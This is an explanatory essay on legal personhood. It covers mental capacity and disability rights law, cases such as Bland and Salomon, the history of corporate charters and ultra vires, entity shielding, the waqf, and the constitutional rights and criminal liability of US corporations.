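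Patients who fail the capacity test do not always get the treatment they refused. University Hospital Southampton describes the case of Mr B, whom a judge found unable to weigh the evidence about his infected foot. But Mr B had opposed amputation for a year and had long-standing religious beliefs and a "fierce independence". After meeting him, the judge declined to authorise the operation. More recently, a judge authorised surgery for LE, a 46-year-old woman with schizophrenia and gangrene in her fingers and toes, although she wanted to wait. The law firm Mills & Reeve reported the case in *Court of Protection authorises lifesaving amputation in a best interests case* (2026).

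### The challenge from disability rights

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) requires governments to recognise disabled people's legal capacity "on an equal basis with others". The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, interpreted this very broadly in *General comment No. 1* (2014). It divided legal capacity into standing to hold rights and agency to exercise them, which correspond roughly to passive and active personhood, and held that all people have both "simply by virtue of being human". Under this interpretation, a state may not grant one without the other, so a government that lets a disabled man own a house but ignores his decision to sell it breaches the Convention.

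On this reading, the law may not take away a disabled person's legal capacity because of a diagnosis, an unwise choice or a failed test of decision-making ability. The Committee objected that officials apply such tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that the tests rest on the assumption that an assessor can measure the inner workings of another person's mind.

*Re C* gives the second objection some support, since a psychiatrist who knew the patient well had let a mistaken prognosis affect her assessment. But a 2005 study by Ruth Cairns and colleagues favours the tests. Two interviewers separately assessed 55 psychiatric inpatients, and their verdicts agreed closely (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). Both interviewers could still have been wrong, but their agreement makes it hard to dismiss their judgments as arbitrary.

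The Committee wants supported decision-making to replace guardians who decide for people. Suppose a woman with a learning disability wants a bank account. The bank explains the terms in plain language, two friends she has chosen go through them with her, and she signs. The contract is hers, and she can dismiss them as supporters at any time. Kurki calls such a group a "circle of support". Outsiders must be able to challenge a supporter who ignores her wishes, and the law must protect her from threats and manipulation while respecting her right to take risks and make mistakes. If nobody can discover what she wants after serious efforts, others must follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than their own view of her best interests.

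The Committee still let ability count for children, through their age and maturity, and it allowed governments to restrict legal capacity on grounds that apply equally to everyone, such as bankruptcy. Some lawyers would therefore keep the ability test but apply it to everyone, with or without an impairment. The Committee answers that a rule can discriminate through its effects, and people with cognitive disabilities would presumably still fail the test most often.

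### Replies and reforms

Many psychiatrists objected to the Committee's reading of the Convention. In *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015, Melvyn Freeman and colleagues warned that it would undermine patients' rights to health, liberty and even life. Someone in a psychotic episode may refuse the treatment that would restore her ability to decide. People given full agency are also held fully responsible for what they do. The UN's human rights office had concluded in 2009 that the Convention requires states to abolish criminal defences based on mental disability, a change that would expose some very ill defendants to conviction.

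A person's wishes can also conflict. When well, a woman with bipolar disorder may ask her family to stop her from giving away her savings, then insist on giving them away during a manic episode. The psychiatrist George Szmukler would follow her settled values, which he calls her will, over her passing preferences. The Committee would let her write an advance plan and choose when it takes effect. But if she denies during the episode that the moment has come, somebody else has to judge her state of mind, and that judgment will be much like a test of her ability to decide.

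Lawyers have also disputed the Committee's reading of the treaty, and its comments do not bind governments. Article 12 calls for safeguards to keep measures affecting legal capacity proportionate, brief and open to review, which would be odd if it forbade every restriction. When they ratified the Convention, Canada, Australia and Norway declared that they understood it to permit substitute decisions. In 2014 the Essex Autonomy Project, at the University of Essex, considered the English Act's link to impairment discriminatory and thought its best-interests rule did too little to respect the person's wishes, but it rejected the claim that all substitute decision-making must end.

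Several countries have nonetheless rewritten their laws:

- **Peru** recognised the full legal capacity of disabled adults in 2018 and ended guardianship on grounds of disability. Judges may appoint a supporter when a person cannot express any will.
- **Colombia** banned new guardianship orders in 2019 and provided for review of the old ones. Adults can name supporters in a formal agreement lasting up to five years.
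- **Spain** abolished judicial declarations of incapacity in 2021, but in exceptional cases a court-appointed curator can still act for someone.
- **Ireland** replaced a wardship system dating from 1871 with three levels of help in 2023. At the highest level, a court appoints a representative to decide. Ireland kept an ability test.

All four countries still allow someone to act for an adult who cannot communicate at all. Peru and Colombia moved furthest from the English approach, because they consider mainly whether a person can express a will, however poor her reasoning. Days after Spain's new law took effect, the country's Supreme Court had to decide how much a clearly expressed will counts. A man with a hoarding disorder had filled his home with rubbish and refused help. The court imposed help anyway and authorized entry to clean the home.

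There is little evidence that such reforms improve people's lives. When Nina Kohn and colleagues reviewed supported decision-making in 2013, they found almost no empirical research on whether it worked or whether supporters were quietly making the decisions themselves. After a guardianship legally ends, a dominant brother can control a woman's money as her supporter much as he did as her guardian.

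### Persons with no ability at all

Anthony Bland was seventeen when the crowd at Hillsborough football stadium crushed his lungs on 15 April 1989. Lack of oxygen destroyed his cerebral cortex, the part of the brain that supports consciousness, but his brain stem survived and he went on breathing. Doctors agreed that he felt nothing and never would. With his family's support, the hospital asked the courts to declare that it could lawfully stop feeding him through a tube. The House of Lords, in *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), ruled that it could.

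None of this took away his passive personhood. Lord Goff said, "In law, Anthony is still alive," and a doctor who gave him a lethal injection would have committed murder. Bland was a party to the case through the Official Solicitor, who argued that the feeding should continue. In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Butler-Sloss listed other rights that such a patient keeps. Someone can sue for negligence in his name, manage his property and answer a divorce petition for him.

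The judges did consider inner experience, holding that the doctors' duty to go on feeding Bland had ended because he was permanently unconscious and could no longer benefit. Lord Mustill concluded that he had "no best interests of any kind". Lord Justice Hoffmann, in the Court of Appeal, had thought this kind of reasoning too narrow, because people believe that ignoring a dead person's will wrongs that person. Bland's lack of consciousness therefore reduced the protection his legal status gave him without changing the status itself.

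*Bland* also shows a problem with the Committee's "best interpretation" of a person's will. Anthony Bland had never said what he would want if he were in a vegetative state. His father was sure that he "certainly wouldn't want to be left like that", but Lord Mustill called it a fiction to ask what someone who can know nothing would choose.

Past abilities cannot explain the case of Theresa Pearson, a Florida baby born without most of her brain, though they might explain why Bland kept his status, much as a will remains valid after its maker dies. Her mother had agreed to a caesarean partly to keep the baby's organs fit for transplant. The Supreme Court of Florida acknowledged the need for organs in *In re T.A.C.P.* (1992), since between 30 and 50 per cent of American children under two who needed transplants died waiting. But doctors had managed only twelve successful transplants from such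 infants by 1990, and the judges found no consensus on the ethics. They declined to extend the definition of death to include her. Experts had disagreed about whether she could feel pain, but the court called the dispute moot because its ruling did not depend on the answer.

The Florida judges were defining death and offered no theory of personhood, but the two rulings are still hard to reconcile with the claim that passive personhood depends on ability. Grounding it in purpose explains part of Bland's legal position, because someone had to be able to hold his property and sue for his injuries, but it does not explain why killing him would have been murder. The simplest explanation is that he was a living human being, as the dignity view holds.

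Ability matters more to active personhood, but for adults the law mostly considers it when deciding whether to take powers away. An adult doesn't have to pass a test before signing a lease, for example. Lawmakers do not always take powers away from adults who lack ability. In 2006 Parliament abolished the common-law rule that a person's mental state could bar them from voting, so a woman with severe dementia can still vote, although a capable fifteen-year-old cannot.

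## Corporations chartered for a purpose

Roman lawyers let towns own property and sue, even though a town has no mind and could never pass a test of understanding like Lord Scarman's or the one in the Mental Capacity Act. The jurist Ulpian, writing in the early third century, gave the rule that made this workable. The members of a body do not owe its debts, and they are not owed what others owe to it. A merchant who had lent a town money for grain could sue the town, but he could not collect from a potter who lived there. Ulpian thought it made no difference if new members had replaced all the old ones. Even a sole surviving member could sue in the body's name.

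The Roman state permitted few such bodies. Partners who collected taxes or worked gold, silver and salt mines could form one, and so could bakers and shipowners. A permitted body had common property, a common chest and an agent whose acts counted as the acts of all. If nobody defended it in court, the governor could seize its property and sell it. These rules deal with debts and lawsuits and don't depend on whether a guild can think. *Metaphor and Metaphysics in Company Law* (Walker, 2015) and *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) both trace the idea of the *persona ficta*, or fictitious person, to Roman law. But Dewey quotes the historian F. W. Maitland's admission that no Roman text directly calls such a body a person, still less a fictitious one.

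Medieval church lawyers asked what a corporate body was. Pope Innocent IV (1243–1254) held that a cathedral chapter, the clergy who run a cathedral, was only a name. It had no body or will, so it could not commit a wrong and no bishop could excommunicate it. Other church lawyers added that it had no soul. According to Dewey, the purpose was to make excommunication effective. Excommunicating an abstraction hurt nobody, so the punishment had to fall on every member individually. But a decree that Innocent issued in the 1240s forbade excommunicating a whole body, because innocent members might suffer, and limited the sentence to the guilty ones.

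On either reading, a claim about wills and souls supported a rule about whom to punish. In this case, lawyers asked whether a juristic person had an inner life and decided that it had none, but they left most of its legal powers alone. The chapter kept its land and its standing in court.

### The charter

In England a group normally needed a charter from the Crown to become a corporation. The *Case of Sutton's Hospital* (1612) concerned one such charter. Thomas Sutton wanted to found a hospital with a home for poor men and a school for boys. In 1611 he bought the Charterhouse, a former monastery in London, and King James I made the governors of the planned hospital a corporation. Sutton died that December, and Simon Baxter, a relative who would otherwise have inherited the land, sued for it. Baxter's lawyers argued that no hospital had existed when the king appointed its governors, so the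 corporation was void and could not have received Sutton's land.

The judges disagreed. Sir Edward Coke, who reported the property dispute, wrote that an intended hospital was enough, because the corporation existed only as a legal abstraction. He added that corporations cannot commit treason or be excommunicated, "for they have no souls". Innocent had made the argument about souls more than three and a half centuries earlier. Coke also held that a corporation gained its ordinary powers, such as suing and holding land, when it was created, even if the charter did not list them.

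Two centuries later, Chief Justice John Marshall gave the best-known American account of what a charter does in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819). The college grew out of a charity school for Native American children, which Eleazar Wheelock ran at his own expense, hoping to send them out as missionaries. In 1769 the British Crown granted a charter under which twelve trustees governed the college and chose their own successors. In 1816 the New Hampshire legislature raised the number of trustees to twenty-one and let the state's executive appoint the new ones. It also created a board of twenty-five overseers, most of them state appointees, to control the college's most important decisions. The old trustees sued William Woodward, the college's secretary, who had sided with the state, for the record books, the original charter and the seal.

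The state argued, reasonably, that because the law had created the college, the law could alter it. It also argued that nobody with a personal stake was complaining, since the donors had given their money away, the students came and went, and the trustees had no financial interest to protect.

Marshall answered that the charter was a contract between the donors, the trustees and the Crown, and that the US Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. The trustees could enforce it on behalf of donors who were no longer there to do so. Incorporation had not made the college part of the government, any more than teaching makes a private tutor a public official. Marshall allowed that the changes might be good for the college, but the donors had not agreed to them. He had dealt with a similar dispute as a young lawyer when, according to Oxford University Press, he defended the board of the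 College of William and Mary after it modernised the curriculum and fired a professor.

In the Dartmouth College case, Marshall described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible". He wrote that, as the "mere creature of law", it has only the properties that its charter gives it, expressly or as incidental to its existence. *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021) notes that scholars have found "talismanic meaning" in these two sentences. The next sentence gets less attention, but it ties those properties to the corporation's purpose. Marshall wrote that they are the ones thought best suited "to effect the object for which it was created". The main ones were immortality and individuality, which let a changing series of trustees act as one and hold land without transferring it whenever one of them died.

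States could easily get around this protection. Justice Story, who agreed with Marshall, pointed out that a state could reserve the power to amend a charter when it granted one, and states soon did so routinely.

### The Belgian railway

By the middle of the nineteenth century, founders in England could form a company without a royal charter by registering a memorandum of association, a public document that stated the company's purposes. The Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company registered under the Companies Act 1862. Its memorandum let it make, sell and hire out railway carriages and other railway equipment, act as "mechanical engineers and general contractors", and trade in materials such as timber and coal. Its directors then agreed to finance a railway from Antwerp to Tournai in Belgium, which a contractor named Riche and his brother were to build. The company later backed out, and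 Riche sued.

The company argued in its defence that its own contract was ultra vires, or beyond the powers its memorandum gave it. The judges of the Exchequer Chamber, an appeal court, split evenly. Mr Justice Blackburn, relying on *Sutton's Hospital*, thought that a corporation at common law had a general power to make contracts. In his view, the memorandum limited what the directors should do with the shareholders' money, but Parliament had not taken away the company's power to bind itself.

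In *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Co v Riche* (1875), the House of Lords held that a company formed under the Companies Act 1862 had no inherent common-law powers and that its memorandum was its charter. A contract outside the memorandum was void from the beginning, and even a unanimous vote of the shareholders could not ratify it. Riche could point to the words "general contractors" in the memorandum, but Lord Cairns read them as covering only contracts connected with mechanical engineering, because otherwise the list of objects would not have limited what the company could do.

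The rule sensibly aimed to protect people who had invested in a maker of railway carriages, or lent money to one, and had not agreed to risk that money on building a line in Belgium. But the loss fell on Riche, who was supposed to have read the memorandum and understood the limits it set.

Ashbury lacked the power to make the railway contract because its founders had registered it to do other things. Unlike the rule on children's contracts, this rule did not depend on understanding, and nobody doubted that Ashbury's directors understood the contract. The contract was also void for both sides, whereas a child can usually enforce hers.

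### "Any lawful purpose"

Early charters were narrow partly because legislators feared corporations. Dewey cites the legal scholar Ernst Freund, who described the charter as a convenient way to impose restrictions that lawmakers could not easily place on individuals. Early business corporations were few and often huge, and many were monopolies. Each needed its own charter, which favoured people with friends in the legislature.

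General incorporation laws let any group that met fixed conditions register a company. New York's 1811 law, an early example, covered only certain kinds of manufacturing and limited each company to $100,000 in capital and twenty years of existence. Britain introduced registration in 1844 and limited liability in 1855. Under the 1862 Act, any seven people could form a company for any lawful purpose. The founders now chose the purpose, but under *Ashbury* the company could not act outside it.

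Lawyers responded by listing every purpose a company might want. The Essequibo Rubber and Tobacco Estates, registered in 1910, had an enormous list of objects, and under its last clause courts were not to treat any of them as subordinate to the others. The company underwrote shares in an oil business, and the House of Lords held in *Cotman v Brougham* (1918) that a rubber company with such objects could do so. One of the judges, Lord Wrenbury, called this style of drafting pernicious but found nothing in the statute against it.

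Legislators eventually stopped requiring companies to list specific purposes. In 1896, New Jersey let people form companies for "any lawful business or purpose whatever". Since 1967, founders in Delaware have only had to state that their company will engage in any lawful act or activity. In Britain, a company formed under the Companies Act 2006 has unrestricted objects unless its founders choose to limit them. Even if they do, outsiders can generally enforce a contract that breaks the limit, so Riche would probably win today. The directors may still be liable to the company for making such a contract.

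The older doctrine still applies to bodies with a public or charitable purpose. In 1991 the House of Lords held that English councils had no power to bet on interest rates through contracts known as swaps. The contracts were void, so the banks could not enforce them. A Delaware draft bill of June 2026 would bring back a binding purpose for AI-managed companies.

A corporation's own purpose is therefore distinct from the law's purpose in making corporations legal persons. Dartmouth College existed to educate people, and its charter required it to do so. A modern company may have no purpose more specific than making money legally. Legislators' general aim of encouraging investment can still explain why companies are legal persons, but it puts almost no limit on what any one company does.

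### The bootmaker and his company

Aron Salomon had made boots in London for over thirty years. Four of his sons worked for him and wanted a share of the business. "They troubled me all the while," he said. In July 1892 he turned the business into a company. The Act required seven members, so Salomon, his wife, a daughter and four sons took one share each.

The company bought the business for over £39,000, far more than it was worth. Salomon received 20,000 further shares of £1 each, £10,000 in debentures and about £1,000 in cash. The rest paid off the old business's debts. He now held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares. The debentures also made him a lender to his own company, with a claim on its assets ahead of ordinary creditors.

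The boot trade then slumped. Workers went on strike, and the public bodies that had been Salomon's best customers began dividing their orders among several firms. He borrowed £5,000 from Edmund Broderip on the security of the debentures and lent it to the company, which soon missed an interest payment. Broderip sued in September 1893, and the company went into liquidation. Repaying Broderip would leave about £1,055, which Salomon claimed under the debentures. The unsecured creditors, who were owed £7,733 8s 3d, would then get nothing.

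In *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897), the House of Lords reversed two rulings against Salomon. The trial judge had held that the company was merely Salomon's agent, so Salomon had to cover its debts. The Court of Appeal had called the arrangement a scheme contrary to the true intent of the Act. Lord Halsbury thought the trial judge had contradicted himself, because the business belonged to the company if the company existed, and Salomon had no agent if it did not. The Act required seven shareholders, but they did not have to be independent of one another or own more than one share each.

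Lord Macnaghten wrote, "The company attains maturity on its birth. There is no period of minority". A child in England must wait until eighteen for powers that a company has from the day it is registered. The company can use them at once because adults act for it, in this case Salomon.

The creditors lost out. Macnaghten thought they had only themselves to blame, since they knew they were dealing with a limited company. But he also called it a "great scandal" that debenture holders could take everything in a liquidation, and he thought recent trade creditors should be paid first. Since 2003, English law has set aside part of the assets covered by this kind of security for unsecured creditors. Salomon did not do well out of his company either, and was suing as a pauper by the time his case reached the House of Lords.

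### What the separation is worth

The legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman analysed the economics of this separation in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (2000). Limited liability, which Salomon relied on, protects the owners from the company's creditors. Hansmann and Kraakman argued that the reverse protection, which stops an owner's personal creditors from seizing the company's assets, matters more. In later work with Richard Squire, they called it entity shielding.

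Suppose Anna and Ben each put £50,000 into a bakery company, and a bank lends it £60,000. If the bakery fails and its assets sell for £20,000, the bank loses £40,000. Limited liability means the bank cannot take Anna's house to make up the difference.

Now suppose the bakery is worth £160,000 as a working business, so after the bank's loan Anna and Ben each own £50,000. Sold separately, the ovens and vans would fetch only £90,000. Ben has lost money on a property deal and owes £100,000, and his half of the bakery is all he has. If he and Anna owned the ovens and vans jointly, Ben's creditor could force a sale and take half the proceeds. If a company owns them, the creditor can take only Ben's shares.

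| | Ovens and vans owned jointly | Owned by the company |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | £45,000 | £60,000, as the loan falls due |
| Ben's creditor | £45,000 | shares worth £50,000 |
| Anna | nothing | shares worth £50,000 |
| Total | £90,000 | £160,000 |

The figures are based on Ben's shares selling for their full value, which is optimistic for half of a small bakery. The first column may also overstate Anna's position, because the bank could pursue her for its missing £15,000. Even so, everyone does better when the bakery stays open. The bank also benefits before anything goes wrong, because it can examine the bakery and lend to it without investigating Ben's property deals.

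Hansmann and Kraakman's central argument is that people could arrange much of limited liability by contract, but entity shielding requires a legal rule that binds people who never agreed to it. Anna and Ben could ask the bank to agree to collect only from the bakery's assets. To create entity shielding by contract, Ben would need the same kind of promise from all his current and future personal creditors, and Anna and the bank would have no way to check that he had obtained every one.

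History supports treating the two protections separately. Until 1931, California made shareholders liable for a proportionate part of their companies' debts, though its corporations were legal persons throughout. Magee (2019), in *Impersonal Personhood*, argues that the main purpose of corporate personality is to gather contractual rights and obligations in one place. A flour merchant can sign one contract with the bakery instead of one with each owner. This account fits reasonably well with the one based on protecting assets, since a single party to the contract is more useful to the merchant if its assets are safe from Ben's creditors.

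Limited liability is harder to justify when the creditor never chose to be one. Lord Herschell remarked in *Salomon* that nobody need trust a limited company unless he pleases, but a cyclist hit by the bakery's van had no such choice. If her injuries cost more than the company's assets and insurance can cover, she bears the rest. In 1991 Hansmann and Kraakman proposed making shareholders pay their proportionate share of such claims. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Orts argues that uncritical recognition of business entities has let both owners and managers abuse limited liability.

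### What turned on the theories

Lawyers have disagreed for centuries about what a corporation is. *The Historical Development of the Common-Law Conception of a Corporation* (1903) describes two extreme views. The German jurist Otto von Gierke held that a corporation was a real, living being, while the French jurist Léon Duguit held that it was only a name. Each of the four most important theories was useful to somebody.

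Under the fiction theory, which Dewey traces to Innocent IV, a corporation is a person only in the imagination of lawyers. Companies benefited from this theory, though it looks restrictive. As Dewey observed, a fictitious owner had good title to its property, while its lack of a soul could excuse it from obligations that a human being would have had to meet. It was also harder to hold a company's thousands of changing shareholders responsible for its actions than it had been for Innocent to hold priests responsible for those of their chapter.

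The concession theory holds that a corporation has only the powers that a state grants it. Dewey connects it with the rise of national governments that saw guilds and religious orders as rivals. Under this theory, a corporation might not exist outside the state that created it. In *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839), a man in Alabama refused to pay a Georgia bank, arguing that a Georgia corporation could make no contracts in Alabama. Chief Justice Taney agreed that a corporation "must dwell in the place of its creation", but he ruled for the bank because a corporation could still do business in another state through agents if that state did not object.

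Supporters of the aggregate theory see a corporation as just its members under a collective name. The trial judge in *Salomon* took a similar view when he treated the company as Salomon in another form. The theory suited trade unions because, if a union was only a group of individuals, it had no funds of its own that an employer could sue for. But the argument failed in the *Taff Vale* case (1901), in which a Welsh railway company sued a union over a strike. Mr Justice Farwell reasoned that although the union was not a corporation, it could own property and act through agents, so it must answer for what those agents did. The House of Lords upheld his decision, and Parliament reversed the result in 1906.

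Gierke's real-entity theory held that a group has a will of its own and that the state recognises the group rather than creating it. The theory appealed to people who wanted churches and unions to be independent of governments. In 1900 most of the Free Church of Scotland joined another church, but a small minority refused. The House of Lords gave the minority all the property in 1904, because the donors had given it for the church's original doctrines and the majority had departed from them. Defenders of real group personality were appalled, because they saw a church as a living body that could change its doctrines. Parliament had to intervene the next year to divide the property more sensibly.

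The theories influenced who could sue, who had to pay and whether a group could depart from its founders' wishes, but no one could have used them to predict the powers corporations ended up with. Schane's *The Corporation Is a Person* notes that a corporation can make contracts, buy land, commit torts and sue, but cannot vote, hold public office or be jailed. What a corporation can do is what a business needs to trade, which suggests that lawmakers paid more attention to use than to metaphysics.

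### Purpose without a person

Under Islamic law, property could serve a lasting purpose without a corporation to own it. An owner created a waqf by permanently dedicating land or buildings to a stated use. The rents might support a mosque, a school, a fountain or a soup kitchen. A manager followed the founder's deed, and a judge supervised him. The economist Timur Kuran argues that classical Islamic law recognised only human beings as legal persons, so no separate entity could rewrite the waqf's rules.

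Endowments appealed to founders in large part because rulers were reluctant to confiscate endowed property, which was sacred. A rich official could found a school, appoint himself manager at a good salary and give his relatives jobs, and his family's wealth would be safer than if he had kept it. But endowments were rigid. If a founder had endowed an inn on a trade route and the merchants later took another road, the manager could not simply spend the money on something more useful. The members of a European guild or university, by contrast, could meet and change their own rules.

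Kuran slightly overstates the contrast. Judges sometimes let managers exchange one property for another or grant very long leases, and in Ottoman cities people endowed cash, which managers lent at interest. Some jurists let a manager borrow for a waqf with a judge's permission and repay the loan from the waqf's income, which comes close to treating the waqf itself as the debtor. Kuran also thinks the lack of corporations helps explain why Middle Eastern economies fell behind western Europe's. That is harder to establish, because most British manufacturers of the early industrial revolution also worked through partnerships.

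The waqf still makes it hard to explain personhood by purpose alone. Sutton, like the founder of a waqf, wanted to keep a building in use for the poor after his death. English law could have given him that through a trust, in which human trustees own the property for a stated use. Dewey noted that English lawyers used trusts for much of what Continental lawyers did by other means. A purpose explains why somebody must hold the Charterhouse for the old men and the schoolboys, but making that holder a legal person requires a further reason, such as sparing trustees the endless transfers that Marshall described. Several countries have since found such reasons for the waqf as well. The United Arab Emirates, for example, now gives it legal personality by statute.

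## Constitutional rights and criminal guilt of corporations

To trade, a company must be able to own property, make contracts and sue. American companies have also gained protection for political speech and, in some cases, for religious practice, which trade does not obviously require. The US Constitution never mentions corporations, so judges had to decide whether words such as "citizen" and "person" covered them. They said little about what a corporation is and more about whose interests were at stake.

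### The members behind the name

In the early nineteenth century, Georgia taxed the Savannah branch of the Bank of the United States. The bank refused to pay, and state officials seized two boxes of its silver. The bank sued in a federal court, which could hear the case only if the parties were citizens of different states.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux* (1809), Chief Justice Marshall wrote that a corporation is "certainly not a citizen". He still let the bank sue in federal court, because its members were citizens of Pennsylvania and could use their own right to sue there under the bank's name. He was protecting the interest of the members, who might fear that Georgia's courts would favour Georgians.

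Marshall's rule worked badly once companies had shareholders in many states, since a single shareholder from the opponent's state was enough to keep a company out of federal court. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, notes that the justices overruled *Deveaux* in 1844 and treated a corporation as a citizen of the state that created it. Later justices instead said that the law presumes all the shareholders to be citizens of that state, and they allowed no evidence to the contrary. They still based a company's access to federal court on its shareholders' rights, but no longer considered where those shareholders were actually citizens.

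### What the Court decided in Santa Clara

California's 1879 constitution let most property owners, but not railroads, deduct a mortgage from the taxable value of their property. The Southern Pacific, which had mortgaged its line and land for more than $30 million, refused to pay the tax, and Santa Clara County sued it for $13,366.53. The company's lawyers relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, adopted after the Civil War largely to protect freed slaves. It forbids a state to deny "any person" the equal protection of the laws. Justice Stephen Field had accepted this argument in a similar lower-court case in 1882, reasoning that judges should look past a company's name to the individuals it represents.

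Reclaim Democracy's *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (2012) reproduces the official report of the case. Before the lawyers spoke, Chief Justice Waite announced that the Court did not want to hear argument on whether the Equal Protection Clause applied to these corporations. "We are all of opinion that it does," he said. But the Court decided the case without using the clause. The state tax board had included the fences beside the tracks in its valuation, although only local officials could assess fences. Nobody could work out how much of the tax was for fences, so the county could not collect any of it.

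The reporter, who prepared the decision for publication, noted that the Court had "passed by" the constitutional questions, but his summary at the top stated that corporations are persons under the amendment. Reclaim Democracy, which campaigns against corporate personhood, blames him for the result. That is unfair, because he had written to Waite to check the remark, and Waite confirmed it and left him to decide whether to print it. The justices did hold this view, but they gave no reasons for it and had refused to hear the other side.

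Later judges treated corporate personhood as settled. In 1889 the U.S. Supreme Court cited *Santa Clara* in another case about railway fences, *Minneapolis & St. Louis Railway v. Beckwith*. The Court accepted that the railway was a person but ruled against it, since the justices saw nothing unequal in making it pay double for animals killed where it had failed to put up a fence. Justice Field had given the reason missing from *Santa Clara* in 1888, in *Pembina Mining Co. v. Pennsylvania*, where he described corporations as merely associations of individuals "united for a special purpose". His reason again rested on the members' interest, specifically their interest in property.

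On the same day as *Santa Clara*, the Court ruled in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* that San Francisco could not enforce a laundry ordinance only against Chinese owners. Atkinson (2022) traces long-standing connections between the two cases and argues that corporate lawyers' broad reading of equal protection prevailed in both.

### Speech for the sake of listeners

In 1976 Massachusetts was to hold a referendum on a graduated income tax. A state law barred banks and business corporations from spending money on a referendum unless the referendum materially affected their business, and the law specified that a vote on individuals' taxes did not. The First National Bank of Boston and four other companies wanted to campaign against the tax.

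The corporations won by five votes to four in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978). Justice Powell asked whether the law restricted the kind of speech that the First Amendment was meant to protect, rather than whether corporations have the same free-speech rights as human beings. He was protecting the listeners, and he thought an argument about taxes could inform voters whoever had paid for it.

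Justice Rehnquist dissented, relying on Marshall's opinion in *Dartmouth College*. He argued that a state that charters a company for business must let it own property, or the charter would be useless, but that a company can do business without taking part in politics. He added that perpetual life and limited liability, though useful in commerce, might be dangerous in an election. Rehnquist would have given a company only the rights its purpose required, whereas that purpose hardly matters under Powell's approach.

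The Court went further in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010). Citizens United, a conservative non-profit corporation, had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton, then a presidential candidate, and wanted to offer it free to cable subscribers. Federal law barred corporations from paying for such broadcasts shortly before a primary. The justices struck down the ban by five to four and let corporations spend unlimited amounts on elections, provided they act independently of the candidates. Justice Kennedy relied on voters' interest in hearing every speaker and also described corporations as associations of citizens, so he was protecting members as well as listeners.

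Justice Stevens objected that corporations have "no consciences, no beliefs, no feelings, no thoughts, no desires". Judges rarely give a corporation's lack of inner experience as a reason to limit its rights. The majority did not claim that corporations have feelings. If the First Amendment protects speech for the sake of its listeners, it can protect a corporation's speech whether or not the corporation feels anything.

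### The owners' religion

Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops with about 13,000 employees, belonged to the Greens, a Christian family. Federal rules required its health plan to cover twenty kinds of contraception. The Greens believed four of them could destroy an embryo, but leaving those four out would have cost the company up to $1.3 million a day.

*Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014) was decided under a statute, though people often cite it as a constitutional case. The Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 protects "a person's" exercise of religion, and a general federal law defines "person" to include corporations unless the context indicates otherwise. Justice Alito, writing for a majority of five, held that the Act covered closely held companies such as Hobby Lobby. He wrote that a corporation is a form of organisation that people use for their own ends, and that protecting its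 religious freedom protects the people who own and control it.

Justice Ginsburg answered that the Greens had chosen to separate themselves from the business and so did not have to pay its debts. She thought it inconsistent to treat owner and company as two persons for debts but as one for religion. She also pointed to the employees, who did not all share the Greens' beliefs and would bear the burden. Alito did not really remove the inconsistency. His best reply was that Congress had decided to protect religious practice generously, and that a family should not have to give up its faith to use the corporate form.

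### Rights that the courts refused

Edwin Hale, an officer of a company that a federal grand jury was investigating over a suspected tobacco monopoly, refused to answer questions or hand over the company's papers. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination is personal, so he could not claim it for the company. The Court treated the corporation as a creation of the state, which grants its powers and may investigate whether it has abused them. That would be impossible if the corporation could withhold its records. But the Court also ruled that the company had some protection against unreasonable searches, and that the demand for its papers was too broad. Here it treated the corporation as a group of citizens, who do not give up every constitutional protection by incorporating.

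This rule can also apply to a company's owner. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), a man who was the only shareholder of his companies had to hand over their records even though the contents might incriminate him. He could have resisted if he had run the business in his own name.

In *FCC v. AT&T* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously held that corporations have no "personal privacy" under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts some records if releasing them would invade such privacy. AT&T had told the Federal Communications Commission that it might have overcharged the government for services to schools, and a group representing its competitors asked to see the documents. AT&T argued that the exemption covered companies because the Act defines "person" to include corporations. Chief Justice Roberts replied that an adjective can differ in meaning from its related noun, as "crabbed"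 does from "crab", and that people do not use "personal" for companies. The Court did not decide whether companies have any constitutional right to privacy.

Corporations cannot vote in American state or federal elections, because state laws reserve the vote for human citizens of a certain age who live in the area. If companies could vote, anyone who wanted another vote could also register another company. In 2018 the city of Newark, Delaware, let property-owning companies vote in a local referendum, and one man voted 31 times. Companies do sometimes vote in elections for bodies with a narrow purpose. In 1973 the Supreme Court allowed a California water storage district to give votes only to landowners, including farming companies, in proportion to the value of their land, because the landowners paid for the district and it did little besides manage their water.

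### How a company can be guilty

For centuries English lawyers doubted that a corporation could commit a crime, since it has no mind to form intent. The US Supreme Court addressed the question in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). The railroad's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per hundred pounds. Its traffic managers secretly refunded five cents of that to a favoured sugar refiner, which was a federal crime. A jury convicted the railroad and its assistant traffic manager, and the judge fined the railroad $108,000.

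The company argued that the fine punished innocent shareholders without a hearing. The justices held that Congress could treat the managers' acts and intentions as the company's, because the managers had set the rates as part of their jobs. The main reason for attributing the managers' intent to the company was practical. Corporations carried on most of the country's business, and the government could not control rebates if it could punish only the employees who arranged them.

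American federal courts now generally hold a company liable for an employee's crime if the employee was acting within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The company may be liable even if it had told the employee not to do it. In 1972 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels after a purchasing agent threatened a supplier with a boycott, although his manager had told him not to. English judges traditionally looked for guilt only in a company's "directing mind", such as a board member. In 1971 the House of Lords acquitted Tesco because the employee at fault was the manager of a single shop. Parliament widened the test in 2023 to include senior managers in cases of economic crime.

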